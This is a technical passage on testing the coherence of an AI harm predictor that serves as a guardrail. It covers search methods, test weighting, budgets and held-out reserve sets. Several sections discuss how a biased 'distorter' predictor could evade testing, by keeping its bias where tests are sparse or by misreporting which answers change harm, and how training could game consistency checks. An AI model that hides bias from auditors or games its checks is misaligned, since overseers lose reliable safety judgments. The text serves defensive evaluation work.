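An evolutionary search over linked sets can use the gap as the fitness, and it is usually best to vary the context. Changing the statements can easily break the relation between them, but a new context can't make a correct negation or "and" relation false if every query in the set uses it, because the rules of probability hold in every context. The exception is a context that changes what the words mean, for instance by saying that the speaker uses "not" ironically, so a person should read the highest-scoring contexts before anyone treats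 them as failures.

### Searching with access to the weights

Evolutionary search makes random changes and learns from the results. A tester who has the network's weights can calculate which changes look promising. The answers depend smoothly on the numbers that represent each word inside the network, so calculus gives the direction in which the gap grows. *Gradient-guided search* uses this as follows:

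1. Put the same context in front of every query in the set and compute the gap.
2. Run backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to estimate how much each possible word replacement would change the gap.
3. Test the few dozen replacements with the highest estimates, since the estimates are often wrong for whole words.
4. Keep the best one and repeat.

A context of 200 words and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 20 million single-word replacements. Backpropagation ranks all of them at once, while evolutionary search can try only a few. But a search guided by backpropagation often ends in gibberish. Gaps found that way still prove that the predictor is incoherent, though they may have little bearing on its behaviour with real users. The tester can reduce the problem by penalising text to which a language model assigns low probability.

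The legal experiments by Fluri and colleagues, which used no repeated search, suggest how much even a little information from inside the network can help. They had a language model paraphrase one fact in each of 500 human rights cases, which shouldn't affect a prediction about whether the case involves a violation. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction flipped only in cases where it had been close to 50%. When they chose the fact that the network's final attention layer weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions flipped.

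### Language models that propose sets

A language model can also run the search. The tester shows it some sets with their gaps and asks what the worst ones have in common. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes new sets to test it, and revises it based on the results. Suppose the predictor gives incoherent answers about a dam failing during a storm. Small mutations would produce more questions about dams and storms, but a language model might propose that the predictor fails on pairs of dangers that make each other worse, and write questions about a power cut during a heatwave.

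Language models can also help find contradictions in prose. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asked models three moral questions about each scenario. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the replies into formal logic, then checked each pair for contradictions. A tester could check the explanations behind a predictor's answers in the same way.

Any search that rewrites statements favours sets with false relations, so the tester should check each relation before using the set to generate new ones. Suppose 5% of the sets in the first round have a false relation and all of these show large gaps. If the search keeps the tenth of the sets with the largest gaps, half of those kept can have false relations, and the next round is generated from them. Experts who reviewed 50 of the navigation requests written for Sorokin and colleagues judged 93.5% of them valid. The same rate for linked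 queries would leave far too many bad sets.

### Learning which relation types fail

Coherence testing is a form of what software engineers call *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether related inputs to a program produce outputs that are related in the expected way. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relation types. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the models failed 18% of the tests on average, but up to 80% for some relation types. A tester who knew which types had the highest failure rates could find failures much faster.

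The types of linked queries that expose the most failures vary from one system to another. Leela failed mirroring less often than any other relation, but a neural version of Stockfish, another chess engine, failed it almost as often as any other relation. So the tester has to learn during testing which types find the most failures, while still trying the others often enough to notice if they do better. Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

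Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, give a procedure that also takes the individual input into account:

1. Pick an input and describe it as a list of numbers.
2. Predict from that description which relation type is most likely to produce a failure.
3. Usually test that type, but pick one at random a tenth of the time.
4. Record a reward of 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and update the predictions.

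One test of the bandit used image recognition, where the relations were that flipping, rotating or recolouring a picture shouldn't change the label the system gives it. Turning pictures upside down made the system misclassify 92% of horses but only 15% of aeroplanes, so the best relation to test depends on the picture. The system classified 96.6% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 72.9% when the alterations were chosen at random and to 54.0% when the bandit chose them.

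In the earlier results on linked forecasting questions, o1-mini failed 46% of sets on average across the ten relation types, and 65% for "and-or", the worst type. A bandit that learned only to prefer "and-or" would therefore find at most 1.4 times as many failures per set as an even mix of all ten types. But an "and-or" set takes four queries, compared with two for a negation pair. Negation produces the most failures per query, 0.29 compared with 0.15 for the even mix.

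Gains on other language models have been modest too. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method of ordering relation types that needed 10% to 19% fewer tests to find a first fairness fault than random and distance-based ordering did. Choosing the relation type to suit the context might work better, as it did with pictures.

A bandit that gets the same reward for every failure will also use most of its queries on one type of set where failures are easy to find. In the o1-mini example, it would choose almost only negation pairs. A tester can prevent this by reducing the reward for failures that resemble earlier ones, or by reserving some queries for each type.

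### Exact search for a violated inequality

The searches described so far look for new queries to ask. The answers the tester already has may also contain unnoticed contradictions, which an exact search can find without further queries.

It relies on a fact about geometry. A list of n answers is a point in n-dimensional space, and each possible world is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent lists are the weighted averages of these worlds. They form a solid with flat faces, and each face corresponds to a linear inequality that every coherent list must satisfy. An incoherent list lies outside the solid, so it violates at least one inequality. In the example from 1988, the answers were 0.8 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for "if A then B". They violate

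P(A) + P(if A then B) − P(B) ≤ 1,

because the left side comes to 1.1. The inequality also gives the bettor a Dutch book: sell tickets on the first two statements and buy one on B.

The solid usually has far too many faces to list. *Constraint generation* avoids listing them by searching for an inequality that the current answers violate, preferably the one they violate most. To repair the answers, a program adds that inequality to a list, adjusts the answers to satisfy everything on the list, and searches again. A tester who only wants to find failures can stop after the search.

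For cycles of yes-or-no statements, where small checks often miss incoherence, this search is fast. Two researchers on probabilistic models, David Sontag and Tommi Jaakkola, used it in 2007. It relies on the cycle conditions given earlier: if we choose "same" or "different" for each pair, with an odd number of "different", the probabilities that the choices fail must add up to at least 1. The program looks for the cycle and choices with the smallest total:

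1. Make two copies of every statement, one on a left side and one on a right side.
2. For each pair the tester asked about, let d be the probability that the two statements differ. Join their copies on the same side by a road of length d, and their copies on opposite sides by a road of length 1 − d.
3. Find the shortest route from each statement's left copy to its right copy. Such a route changes sides an odd number of times.
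4. If any route is shorter than 1, the answers are incoherent. The shortest route of all shows where they violate a cycle inequality most.

Suppose A, B, C and D each say that a particular river will flood, and the predictor's answers imply these probabilities that exactly one river in a pair floods:

| Pair | A and B | B and C | C and D | D and A | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that they differ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

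The shortest route for A passes through B, C and D on the left and crosses over on the last road. Its length is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7, which is 0.3 too short. D and A can differ only if two neighbours in the chain A, B, C, D differ, which has a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, but the predictor gave a probability of 0.7 that D and A differ. The two triangles in this example also fail, but only by 0.1 and 0.2.

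With 1,000 statements and 2,000 pairs, this takes 1,000 shortest-route calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds, even though the number of cycles may be enormous. The search would still miss the incoherent answers about the five councillors, because they satisfy every cycle inequality.

### Exact search in prediction markets

Operators of prediction markets developed these methods further because incoherent prices cost them money. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) gives the example of Intrade, an Irish market that priced each question separately. Its system allowed "Romney to sweep the first five primaries including Iowa" to cost more than "Romney to win Iowa".

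Their own system also prices small groups of questions separately, so it can quote prices quickly. A second program then searches for violated inequalities and makes the trades that correct them, which earns the operator the sure profit. It checks only some kinds of inequality, because finding every violation is NP-hard even when each statement joins only two events with "and". Some incoherence may therefore remain. They evaluated the system on more than 300,000 probability judgements about the 2008 US presidential election. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, describe a live version from 2012 in which users could bet on any of millions of combinations.

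Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, tried to remove all the incoherence. They replayed bets on a 2010 college basketball tournament in which 64 teams played 63 games, giving 2^63 possible outcomes. Like the solver Finger describes, their program starts with a few worlds and keeps adding one that improves the fit. Fit is measured here by the distance from the market's prices to the closest weighted average of those worlds. An integer-programming solver, software for problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers, finds each new world. When no new world reduces the distance, the distance that remains equals the largest profit a trader could be sure of making.

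With a limit of 30 minutes per attempt, the program first succeeded after 45 games had finished, when the other 18 still allowed about 262,000 outcomes. From then on, the corrected prices were better forecasts than prices corrected only with a fixed list of inequalities. The median improvement in the accuracy score was 38% for individual quantities and 9% for the bundles that traders bought. A coherence tester could run the solver for days, because a predictor's recorded answers don't change and the tester, unlike a market, doesn't have to keep up with traders.

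The tester has to write down the logic that connects the statements. In the basketball market, Duke and Cornell could meet in the fifth round, so at most one of them could win five or more games. If that rule is missing, the solver will accept prices that give each team a 0.6 chance of winning five or more.

Exact methods can also help choose the next question. Given coherent answers so far, a linear program finds the lowest and highest coherent probability for any new statement. If the predictor has assigned 0.9 to A and 0.95 to B, its answer for "A and B" must lie between 0.85 and 0.9 to be coherent. If it has assigned 0.5 to both, any answer from 0 to 0.5 is coherent. A careless answer is more likely to fall outside a narrower range, so the first pair makes the better test.

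### How to read the results of a search

Failures found by a search show that the predictor can fail, but the share of tests that fail doesn't measure how often it will. In the chess experiment, differences above 0.5 were between four and ten times as common in the three searches as on random boards. A search can also count one problem many times because it creates new tests from earlier failures.

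Comparing predictors by the number of failures found is risky for the same reason. Giving each the same searcher and budget makes the comparison fairer, but the searcher may still be better at finding one predictor's failures than another's.

A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret, because nobody knows how likely it was to reach any given failure. Its passes therefore don't put an upper limit on the failure rate, as passes on random draws would. The 3/N limit does still apply to the first generation, which is drawn at random, whatever the search does afterwards.

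For Leela, only one of the three searches found a score difference above 1.0, which is half the scale. Random sampling and the other two searches, including the first, found none. A tester who had run only the first search would have seen no sign of such a failure.

### The strongest possible searcher

One response is to ask for a predictor that no searcher could beat. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) makes this idea precise in a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A reasoner publishes prices for statements every day while a separate process gradually proves theorems. Traders bet against the prices. Each trader is a program that must choose its bets for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

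We judge a trader by the value of its bets in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit over time. The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader exploits it. Garrabrant et al. showed that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion, though their construction is much too slow to use. They also proved that the reasoner's prices become coherent in the limit.

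De Finetti's bettor needs a sure profit from one list of prices. Under the logical induction criterion, a trader may keep finding small mistakes for years, but there can't be an endless supply of them. This makes the criterion a natural ideal for a coherence tester. The tester's own search amounts to a single trader with a small budget, so finding nothing shows only that this trader failed to make money.

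But the criterion concerns only the long run. A reasoner could publish absurd prices for its first million days and still satisfy it, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a finite time. So no finite test can show whether a predictor meets the criterion. The criterion also describes a reasoner that revises its prices every day, whereas the predictor under test is usually a fixed network. Fluri and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that a search can eventually find inconsistencies, but add that nobody knows whether it can find the important ones efficiently.

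### Planting failures to test the searcher

A tester can measure how well a searcher finds failures by altering a predictor's answers in known places, running the search without telling the searcher where, and counting how many of the altered places it finds. If the search uses only the answers, a small program between the predictor and the searcher can make the alterations, for example by lowering one kind of harm estimate by 0.2 whenever the conversation is in French. If the search uses gradients, the failures must be inside the network, so the tester has to put them there by extra training.

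Software engineers do something similar when they plant errors in programs to see whether their tests catch them. Spieker and Gotlieb mention a study that did this with trained classifiers, where relation checks from earlier research caught only a limited share of the many planted errors.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested whether language models notice contradictions. Each model received 380 sets of contradictory statements about where objects lay on a fictional map. It could either work out how two of the objects were related or point out that the statements conflicted. GPT-4o noticed 15% of the contradictions, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%. The models were given the contradictions, so this measures recognition rather than search. Still, a search that relied on GPT-4o to recognise contradictions would have discarded most of those it found.

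Suppose a search finds 18 of 20 planted failures. The tester can then be 95% confident that the search finds at least 72% of failures like those. If the search also finds nine real failures, a simple estimate of the total is 9 × 20/18, or ten, which would leave one undiscovered. This estimate is reliable only if real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, so the planted ones should vary in size, subject and the number of conditions that trigger them.

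Planted failures should also vary in how they begin. Suppose a failure depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, out of 1,000 that the tester has listed. If the gap grows a little with each condition that holds, and noise doesn't hide the change, the search can switch the conditions one at a time and identify all 20 in about 1,000 steps. If the gap stays at zero until all 20 hold, the search can't tell when it is getting closer, so it does no better than random draws. With 50,000 contexts in which each condition is set by coin toss, it would have a 4.7% chance of finding the failure. A search may find nearly all the gradual failures and almost none of the sudden ones, so the tester should report the two results separately.

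## Weighting tests towards queries that decide actions, and dividing the budget

The methods so far treat two gaps of the same size as equally serious. In deployment, though, a gap does damage only if it changes what the system does. Suppose a guardrail blocks any output whose estimated chance of harm is 1% or more. If the predictor answers 0.5% where its other answers imply 2%, the guardrail releases an output it would have blocked at 2%. If the predictor answers 50% where its other answers imply 40%, the gap is nearly seven times as large, but the guardrail blocks the output either way.

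A query is *safety-relevant* if its answer can change whether the system allows a risky output or action. The harm an error does depends heavily on whether it affects such a query. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe two forecasters with the same average error, say 0.05. One always answers 0.5 when the true chance is 0.55, so someone who treats the event as a toss-up and bets against it wins 45% of the time instead of 55%. The other forecaster's answers are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1, and each is 0.05 too high. For a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, relying on these answers lowers the average payoff by at most about 0.0025, because only the few answers near the decision's threshold lead to a wrong choice.

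### A weight for each query

A tester can weight each query by multiplying three numbers: how often the query arises, the chance that a plausible gap would change the decision, and how bad the wrong decision would be.

We can estimate the chance of a flip from past tests. Suppose the predictor's gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and the threshold is 1%. A gap then pushes an estimate of 1.5% below the threshold about 21% of the time, an estimate of 2% about 8% of the time, an estimate of 5% about 0.05% of the time, and an estimate of 40% practically never. If two queries differ only in their estimates, the one at 2% deserves over 150 times the weight of the one at 5%.

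The bell curve describes ordinary errors, but a distorter could move an estimate from 40% to 0.5% in one step. A tester who worries about distorters should therefore set a minimum for the chance of a flip, such as 1%, so that no query about serious harm gets a negligible weight.

Wrongly releasing an answer usually does more harm than wrongly blocking one. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and note that a system needs a separate analysis where withholding one is itself risky. A question about a medical emergency would be an example.

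Weights should also fall off gradually with distance from the threshold. Gopalan and Hu show the problem that sharp cut-offs can cause, using a forecaster that answers 50% for two inputs when an event always follows the first and never follows the second. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time when the answer is 50%. If the answers change to 50.1% and 49.9%, the most popular measure of calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499, because it is now calculated separately for each input. Measures with gradually changing weights change only slightly.

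### Drawing by weight and correcting for it

Once the queries have weights, the tester can draw the important ones more often than they arise in deployment. This is importance sampling again, and the failure rate needs a correction. For N draws, the estimate is

(1/N) × the sum, over all failures, of (share in deployment ÷ share in tests).

Suppose queries near the threshold make up 1% of decisions but half of the 1,000 queries drawn for testing. Each failure near the threshold then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure elsewhere counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With ten failures near the threshold and five elsewhere, the estimated failure rate is (0.2 + 9.9)/1,000, or 1.01%. If a failure near the threshold does 100 times as much harm as one elsewhere, the ten near the threshold still account for two-thirds of the expected harm.

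The correction becomes unstable if the tests rarely draw a kind of query that is common in deployment. If a kind of query makes up 10% of deployment but only 0.01% of the draws, each failure on it counts as 1,000, so a single such failure in 1,000 draws would put the estimated failure rate at 100% or more. A simple remedy is to draw a fifth of the sets exactly as they arise in deployment, so that no failure can count as more than five.

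The tester also has to decide how many draws each kind of query should get. The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave the standard answer in 1934. To estimate the total cost as precisely as possible, make the number of draws for each kind proportional to

share of decisions × cost of a failure × √(r(1 − r)),

where r is a guess at its failure rate. The table divides 10,000 tests in this way, counting as a failure only a gap that flips a decision. Its last column is for a predictor that will probably pass everything.

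| Kind of query | Share of decisions | Guessed failure rate | Cost of a failure | Tests, Neyman's rule | Tests, if all will probably pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 95% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,130 | 3,738 |
| Technical, far from the threshold | 4% | 1% | 10 | 1,497 | 2,426 |
| Near the threshold | 1% | 4% | 100 | 7,373 | 3,836 |

If the guesses are right, the expected loss is 0.045 per decision. Allocating tests by Neyman's rule estimates this loss with a standard error of 0.003, compared with 0.020 when queries are drawn in proportion to their frequency in deployment. Proportional sampling would need about 55 times as many tests to be as precise.

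Neyman's rule relies on guessed failure rates, and a guess of zero would mean no tests. For a predictor that passes every test, the upper limit on the cost matters most. Each kind of query adds its share times its cost times 3/n to that limit, where n is its number of draws. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to the *square root* of share times cost, which gives the more even split in the last column. Neyman's split would make the limit almost twice as high. A tester who expects no failures should therefore give the dangerous queries fewer tests than Neyman's rule recommends.

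### What the Scientist AI guardrail compares

The guardrail in the Scientist AI design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the designated harm, H, by at least α compared with silence, rather than applying a fixed probability threshold such as 1%. Every decision therefore depends on two estimates, the probability of harm after release and after silence, and an error in either can flip it. Suppose α is 0.5 and the predictor gives harm a 2% chance after release and a 1% chance after silence. The difference in log-odds is 0.70, so the guardrail withholds the answer. If the predictor raises its estimate for silence to 1.5%, the difference falls to 0.29 and the guardrail releases the answer. A tester who checked only the estimates for release would miss this change.

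High probabilities can matter under this rule too. If the chance of harm after silence is 35%, an estimate of 50% after release leads to a block (a log-odds difference of 0.62), but an estimate of 40% leads to release (0.21). The tester must therefore work out the weights from the rule the system actually uses.

Bengio and colleagues also set a minimum weight for these queries in training. Their training objective is a weighted average of the losses on individual queries, and safety-relevant queries must receive at least a share τ_s of the total weight. They define safety-relevant queries as the harm queries that the guardrail uses, including every query for which releasing the prediction, rather than withholding it, could change the probability of H. They require τ_s to be above zero but don't give a specific value. The weights must also treat futures that are indistinguishable under the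 prior alike, so that the emphasis on safety doesn't create a training incentive to favor one of those futures over another.

With a minimum share τ_s for safety-relevant queries, a low total loss also limits the loss on those queries. If no query has a negative loss, the average loss on safety-relevant queries is at most the total loss divided by τ_s. With a total loss of 0.001 and a share of 5%, that average is at most 0.02. Without a minimum share, a predictor could have a tiny total loss and still be badly wrong about harm.

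This rule is for training, and Bengio and colleagues don't propose using it for testing. In testing, it would reserve a minimum share of the draws for safety-relevant queries. For example, if that share were 20% of 100,000 random draws and all 20,000 passed, this would put an upper bound of 0.015% on the failure rate among those queries.

The tester also needs a way to recognise these queries. Choosing them by topic, or with the help of an unrelated model, is safer than asking the predictor how much each release changes the chance of harm and testing the queries where it reports a large change. A distorter that reports no change for a dangerous answer would remove that answer from the tests.

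### Small shifts that add up

A query can look unimportant by itself and still contribute to harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that many releases, each acceptable on its own, could add up to a large effect. They therefore set a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment, and assume that a guardrail with perfect estimates would meet it. Whoever deploys the system would have to show how the effects of individual releases combine, perhaps by dividing a total risk budget among the releases.

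Suppose a harm starts with a one-in-a-million chance and each release raises its log-odds by 0.01, far below any sensible α. If the effects add, 1,000 releases raise the chance to about 2.2%. Bengio and colleagues use a gradual harm of this kind to illustrate ten thousand wrong answers. In their example, a mental-health chatbot makes 100 users a little more vulnerable on each of 100 turns, and the guardrail wrongly accepts every turn.

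The average gap over many sets can reveal a lean of 0.01, even though no single set would, since the tolerance has to be much larger than that. If gaps vary between sets with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 10,000 independent gaps has a standard error of 0.003, so a lean of 0.01 would stand out clearly. The tester should therefore record the size and direction of every gap on safety-relevant queries, even when the gap is within the tolerance.

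### Testing only what decision-makers use

Research on calibration has formalized the idea that only some errors matter. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider a hospital that receives probabilities for several skin conditions and must choose a treatment. The strongest kind of calibration requires that, among all patients who receive the same list of probabilities, each condition occurs as often as predicted. Checking this takes data for every possible list, and the number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

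Their alternative, *decision calibration*, is a weaker requirement. Each decision-maker has a table giving the loss for each combination of action and outcome. The average loss they calculate from the predictions must equal the average loss they actually suffer. If nobody chooses among more than K actions, the number of samples needed to check this grows only polynomially in K and in the number of conditions. This is because K actions divide the possible predictions into K regions with straight boundaries, and only the average error in each region matters.

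Zhao and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies images of skin lesions into seven categories. In their example of a hospital choosing whether to treat, the true loss was generally much greater than the loss the hospital would have expected from the predictions. After they corrected the network, the true loss almost matched the expected loss. The correction took about five steps in their main tests on these images. It helped less on a task with 1,000 categories.

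A guardrail with a fixed threshold has two actions, release and withhold, so there are only two regions to check. Zhao and colleagues compare predictions with real outcomes. A coherence tester doesn't have those outcomes but can use the probabilities implied by linked answers instead, though this again extends their method. Suppose the guardrail released 10,000 answers for which the predictor's direct harm estimates average 0.3%, while its answers to linked queries imply an average of 0.9%, three times the risk on which the releases were based.

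An average can also obscure a single dangerous answer. If one of those 10,000 answers had a 60% chance of causing harm, it would raise the average by only 0.006 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues warn against applying their guarantee to individual decisions.

According to *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025), the savings largely disappear when losses are nonlinear, as they are for investors who penalise extreme outcomes more heavily. A single yes-or-no harm avoids this problem because its expected loss is a weighted average of two numbers. The problem could return if the tester cares about the size of a harm, such as how many people it affects.

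*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general definition. An auditor receives a case and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of a coin toss weighted by the predictor's probability. The predictor passes if no auditor in a chosen family responds noticeably differently to real and simulated outcomes. The family can include every efficient program, or only auditors that look at what a particular decision-maker would use.

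They distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival. The board may see:

- only patients' files and outcomes
- the prediction for each of those patients as well
- the answers to any queries it likes, including ones about similar patients who aren't in the files
- the predictor's code.

Coherence testers need at least to be able to ask new queries, because most linked queries never arise in deployment. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about computation, that a predictor may have to be far more complex to satisfy auditors who can ask new queries than auditors who see only past predictions. They take this as scientific support for letting auditors query the risk-prediction programs that courts use.

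### What the tester has to know in advance

All these methods require someone to say which decisions and harms matter. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H open. They say that a definition of harm that withstood optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, and that H doesn't have to be perfect for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That doesn't help a tester much, because these methods give no weight to a harm that nobody named.

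The decisions can also change after the test. Zhao and colleagues note that even a single healthcare provider's losses may shift as new treatments become available. If an operator lowers a guardrail's threshold from 1% to 0.1%, queries with estimates near 0.1% now determine what the system releases, but the tester ran few of them under the old weights. The tester then needs new weights and probably new draws.

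Queries that don't mention harm can matter too. When the system estimates the danger of a recipe, the Explainer might propose "the second step destroys the product". That question is purely chemical, but its answer affects the harm estimate. A tester who selects queries by searching for the word "harm" would miss this one.

A narrow focus is also easy to anticipate, because anyone who knows the guardrail's threshold can guess where the tests will be concentrated. A distorter that knew the plan could keep its bias elsewhere, which is a good reason to use much of the budget on queries drawn without the weights.

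### A budget of 250,000 sets

Suppose a tester can afford 250,000 linked sets. At three queries per set and the highest price in Potash's experiment, they would cost about $33,000. One reasonable division is:

| Part | Sets | Cost | What passing every set would justify saying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws matched to deployment | 100,000 | $13,200 | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.003% of such sets fail |
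| Covering contexts | 49,560 | $6,540 | The chosen safety sets passed under every combination of six listed conditions |
| Search | 60,000 | $7,920 | This searcher found nothing with this much effort |
| Reserve | 40,440 | $5,340 | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.0074% of sets like those in the reserve fail in the final version |

Only the random part of the budget gives a limit that applies directly to deployment as a whole. If none of its tests fail, the 3/N rule puts the failure rate at no more than about 0.003%, which still allows about 3,000 failures in 100 million decisions. That would be too few for a plan that needs ten thousand wrong answers, provided each wrong answer makes its set of linked queries fail, but more than enough for a harm that needs only one.

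All 3,000 failures could also be safety-relevant. If 1% of decisions are near the threshold, only about 1,000 of the random draws test such decisions. Even if all 1,000 pass, the failure rate near the threshold could be up to 0.3%, which is 3,000 failures in a million decisions. The tester could instead draw 50,000 sets as they arise in deployment and 50,000 from near the threshold. This would lower the limit near the threshold from 3,000 failures to about 60, but double the limit for everything else to about 6,000. If failures near the threshold are much more harmful, this split is better.

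The covering part tests 20 safety-relevant sets in each of 2,478 contexts, which are enough to include every 6-way combination of 1,000 yes-or-no conditions. It is best to use the same 20 sets in every context. Varying them would cover more statements, but no single set would be tested under every combination.

If the tester builds these contexts by coin toss, the contexts also include many larger combinations. A particular trigger of ten conditions has a 91% chance of appearing in at least one context, but the chance falls to 0.2% for a trigger of 20 conditions. The test results don't give a failure rate, because the contexts don't resemble deployment.

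The search part can start from the 20 safety sets and the worst gaps found in the random part. If the search finds no failures, that supports a claim only about the kinds of failure that the same searcher can find when they are planted.

These proportions are a judgement, and others could be just as sensible. A system that few people use but that controls something dangerous would need fewer random draws and more search.

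### Why some sets stay in reserve

Developers will want to fix the failures that the tests find. Fixing them changes the predictor, so earlier passes no longer put an upper bound on its failure rate. Re-running the failed sets doesn't help much either, because the fix may have worked only on those sets.

An experiment by Paleka and colleagues shows how this can happen. Their *ArbitrageForecaster* takes a question, generates linked questions and asks an ordinary model for all the probabilities. It then treats these as prices, adjusts them to the coherent values that an arbitrageur (a trader who profits from inconsistent prices) would push them towards, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. Further rounds repeat the process on the adjusted forecaster.

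This doesn't guarantee coherence even on the chosen relation. Suppose the model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The adjusted answers to the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ because the first moved towards 0.6 and the second towards 0.7.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions after four rounds. Violations are on the logarithmic measure, and lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts.

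| Relation used for patching | Violation of that relation, before and after | Average violation, all ten relations | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 to 0.003, and 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

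Patching on negation cut the share of failed negation pairs from 43% to 9%, but it raised the share of failed "and" sets from 20% to 65% and made the forecasts less accurate. Patching on expected evidence improved the average for every relation and slightly improved accuracy. A developer who looked only at the patched relation therefore couldn't tell whether patching had made the other answers better or worse.

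These were small experiments on one weak model. Paleka and colleagues tried only a few relations because of the cost. Patching one question on all ten relations takes 49 model calls, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. They warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to do well on the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest sampling the checks at random during training and having an adversary write new ones as possible remedies.

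The reserve should therefore contain more than extra copies of the other tests. If developers had patched a predictor on negation, a reserve of negation pairs would have shown a large improvement. The tester could use two relation types, some topics and one source of questions only in the reserve. The 0.0074% limit then applies to the mixture in the reserve. If deployment has the same mixture, that limit allows about 7,400 failures in 100 million decisions. It is weaker than the limit from the random part, but it applies to the version the developers intend to release.

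### When to stop

The tester should fix the number of random draws before starting, to avoid the temptation to continue until the results look good. A predictor that fails 1% of sets will produce a run of 299 passes after about 1,900 draws on average. A tester who waits for such a run and reports only that run will eventually rule out a 1% failure rate, even though it is the true rate.

A tester can safely stop early after a failure. If the plan was to pass the predictor only after 100,000 draws without a failure, one real failure means it doesn't pass, and the tester can use the remaining queries to find the cause.

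A plan that tolerates a few failures can use the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a failure rate of 0.001% from one of 0.01%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. The predictor passes after about 32,700 draws without a failure, and each failure adds about 25,600 draws to that requirement. The tester rejects the predictor if it fails twice within about the first 18,000 draws. The tester can check the results after every draw because the test already accounts for repeated checks.

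The reserve needs the strictest rule, since it loses its value once developers have seen it. If developers expect to make up to four attempts at a release, the tester can divide the reserve into four parts of 10,110 sets and open one for each attempt. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, each attempt can have at most a 1.25% chance of one. Passing one part then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.043%, nearly six times the limit from using the whole reserve once.

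Search has no natural end, so the tester can either set the number of queries in advance or stop when the searcher has found a chosen share of the planted failures. Stopping because the last few thousand queries found nothing new is less reliable, since the searcher may be stuck.

### What to publish

Readers can't interpret a pass rate without knowing how the tester chose the sets. A report on the tests should include at least:

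- the harmful event, the guardrail's rule and threshold, and the weights
- the source and dates of the logged queries, and the software that ran the predictor
- the tolerance, and the number of draws and failures for each kind of query
- how many sets the tester discarded because their relation was false, and who decided
- how many versions of the predictor the tester tried, what changed between them, and when anyone opened the reserve
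- how many planted failures of each kind the searcher found.

Raw counts are more useful than a single score because readers can apply their own weights to them. A reader who thinks a wrongful release is 1,000 times as harmful as an everyday error, rather than 100 times, can recalculate the expected harm.

The tester shouldn't publish the reserve before using it, but can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single set. After the test, the tester releases the list so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint. A match shows that nobody swapped difficult sets for easy ones after seeing the answers, but it doesn't show that the original choice was good.

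## Whether a distorter could keep its bias out of the tested sets

A linked set exposes a distorter only if the distorter has shifted at least one of the answers and made it inconsistent with the others. The chance of testing such a set depends on how many answers the distorter has to shift, how rare the contexts are in which it shifts them, and whether it can tell a test from a real query.

### Harm that takes many errors

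In Bengio and colleagues' example of a mental-health chatbot, the harm occurs only if the guardrail wrongly accepts 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, a total of 10,000 false safety judgments.

If the guardrail answers 10 million queries over the same period, one in 1,000 is a false judgment. A tester who draws 3,000 of those queries at random and builds a linked set around each has about a 95% chance of including at least one false judgment, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The table shows how quickly this gets harder when fewer false judgments are enough to cause the harm. Costs are again at Potash's highest price, with three queries per set.

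| False judgments the harm requires | Tests for a 95% chance of including one | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | $400 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | $4,000 |
| 100 | 295,000 | $39,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 million | $340,000 |
| 1 | 9.5 million | $1.25 million |

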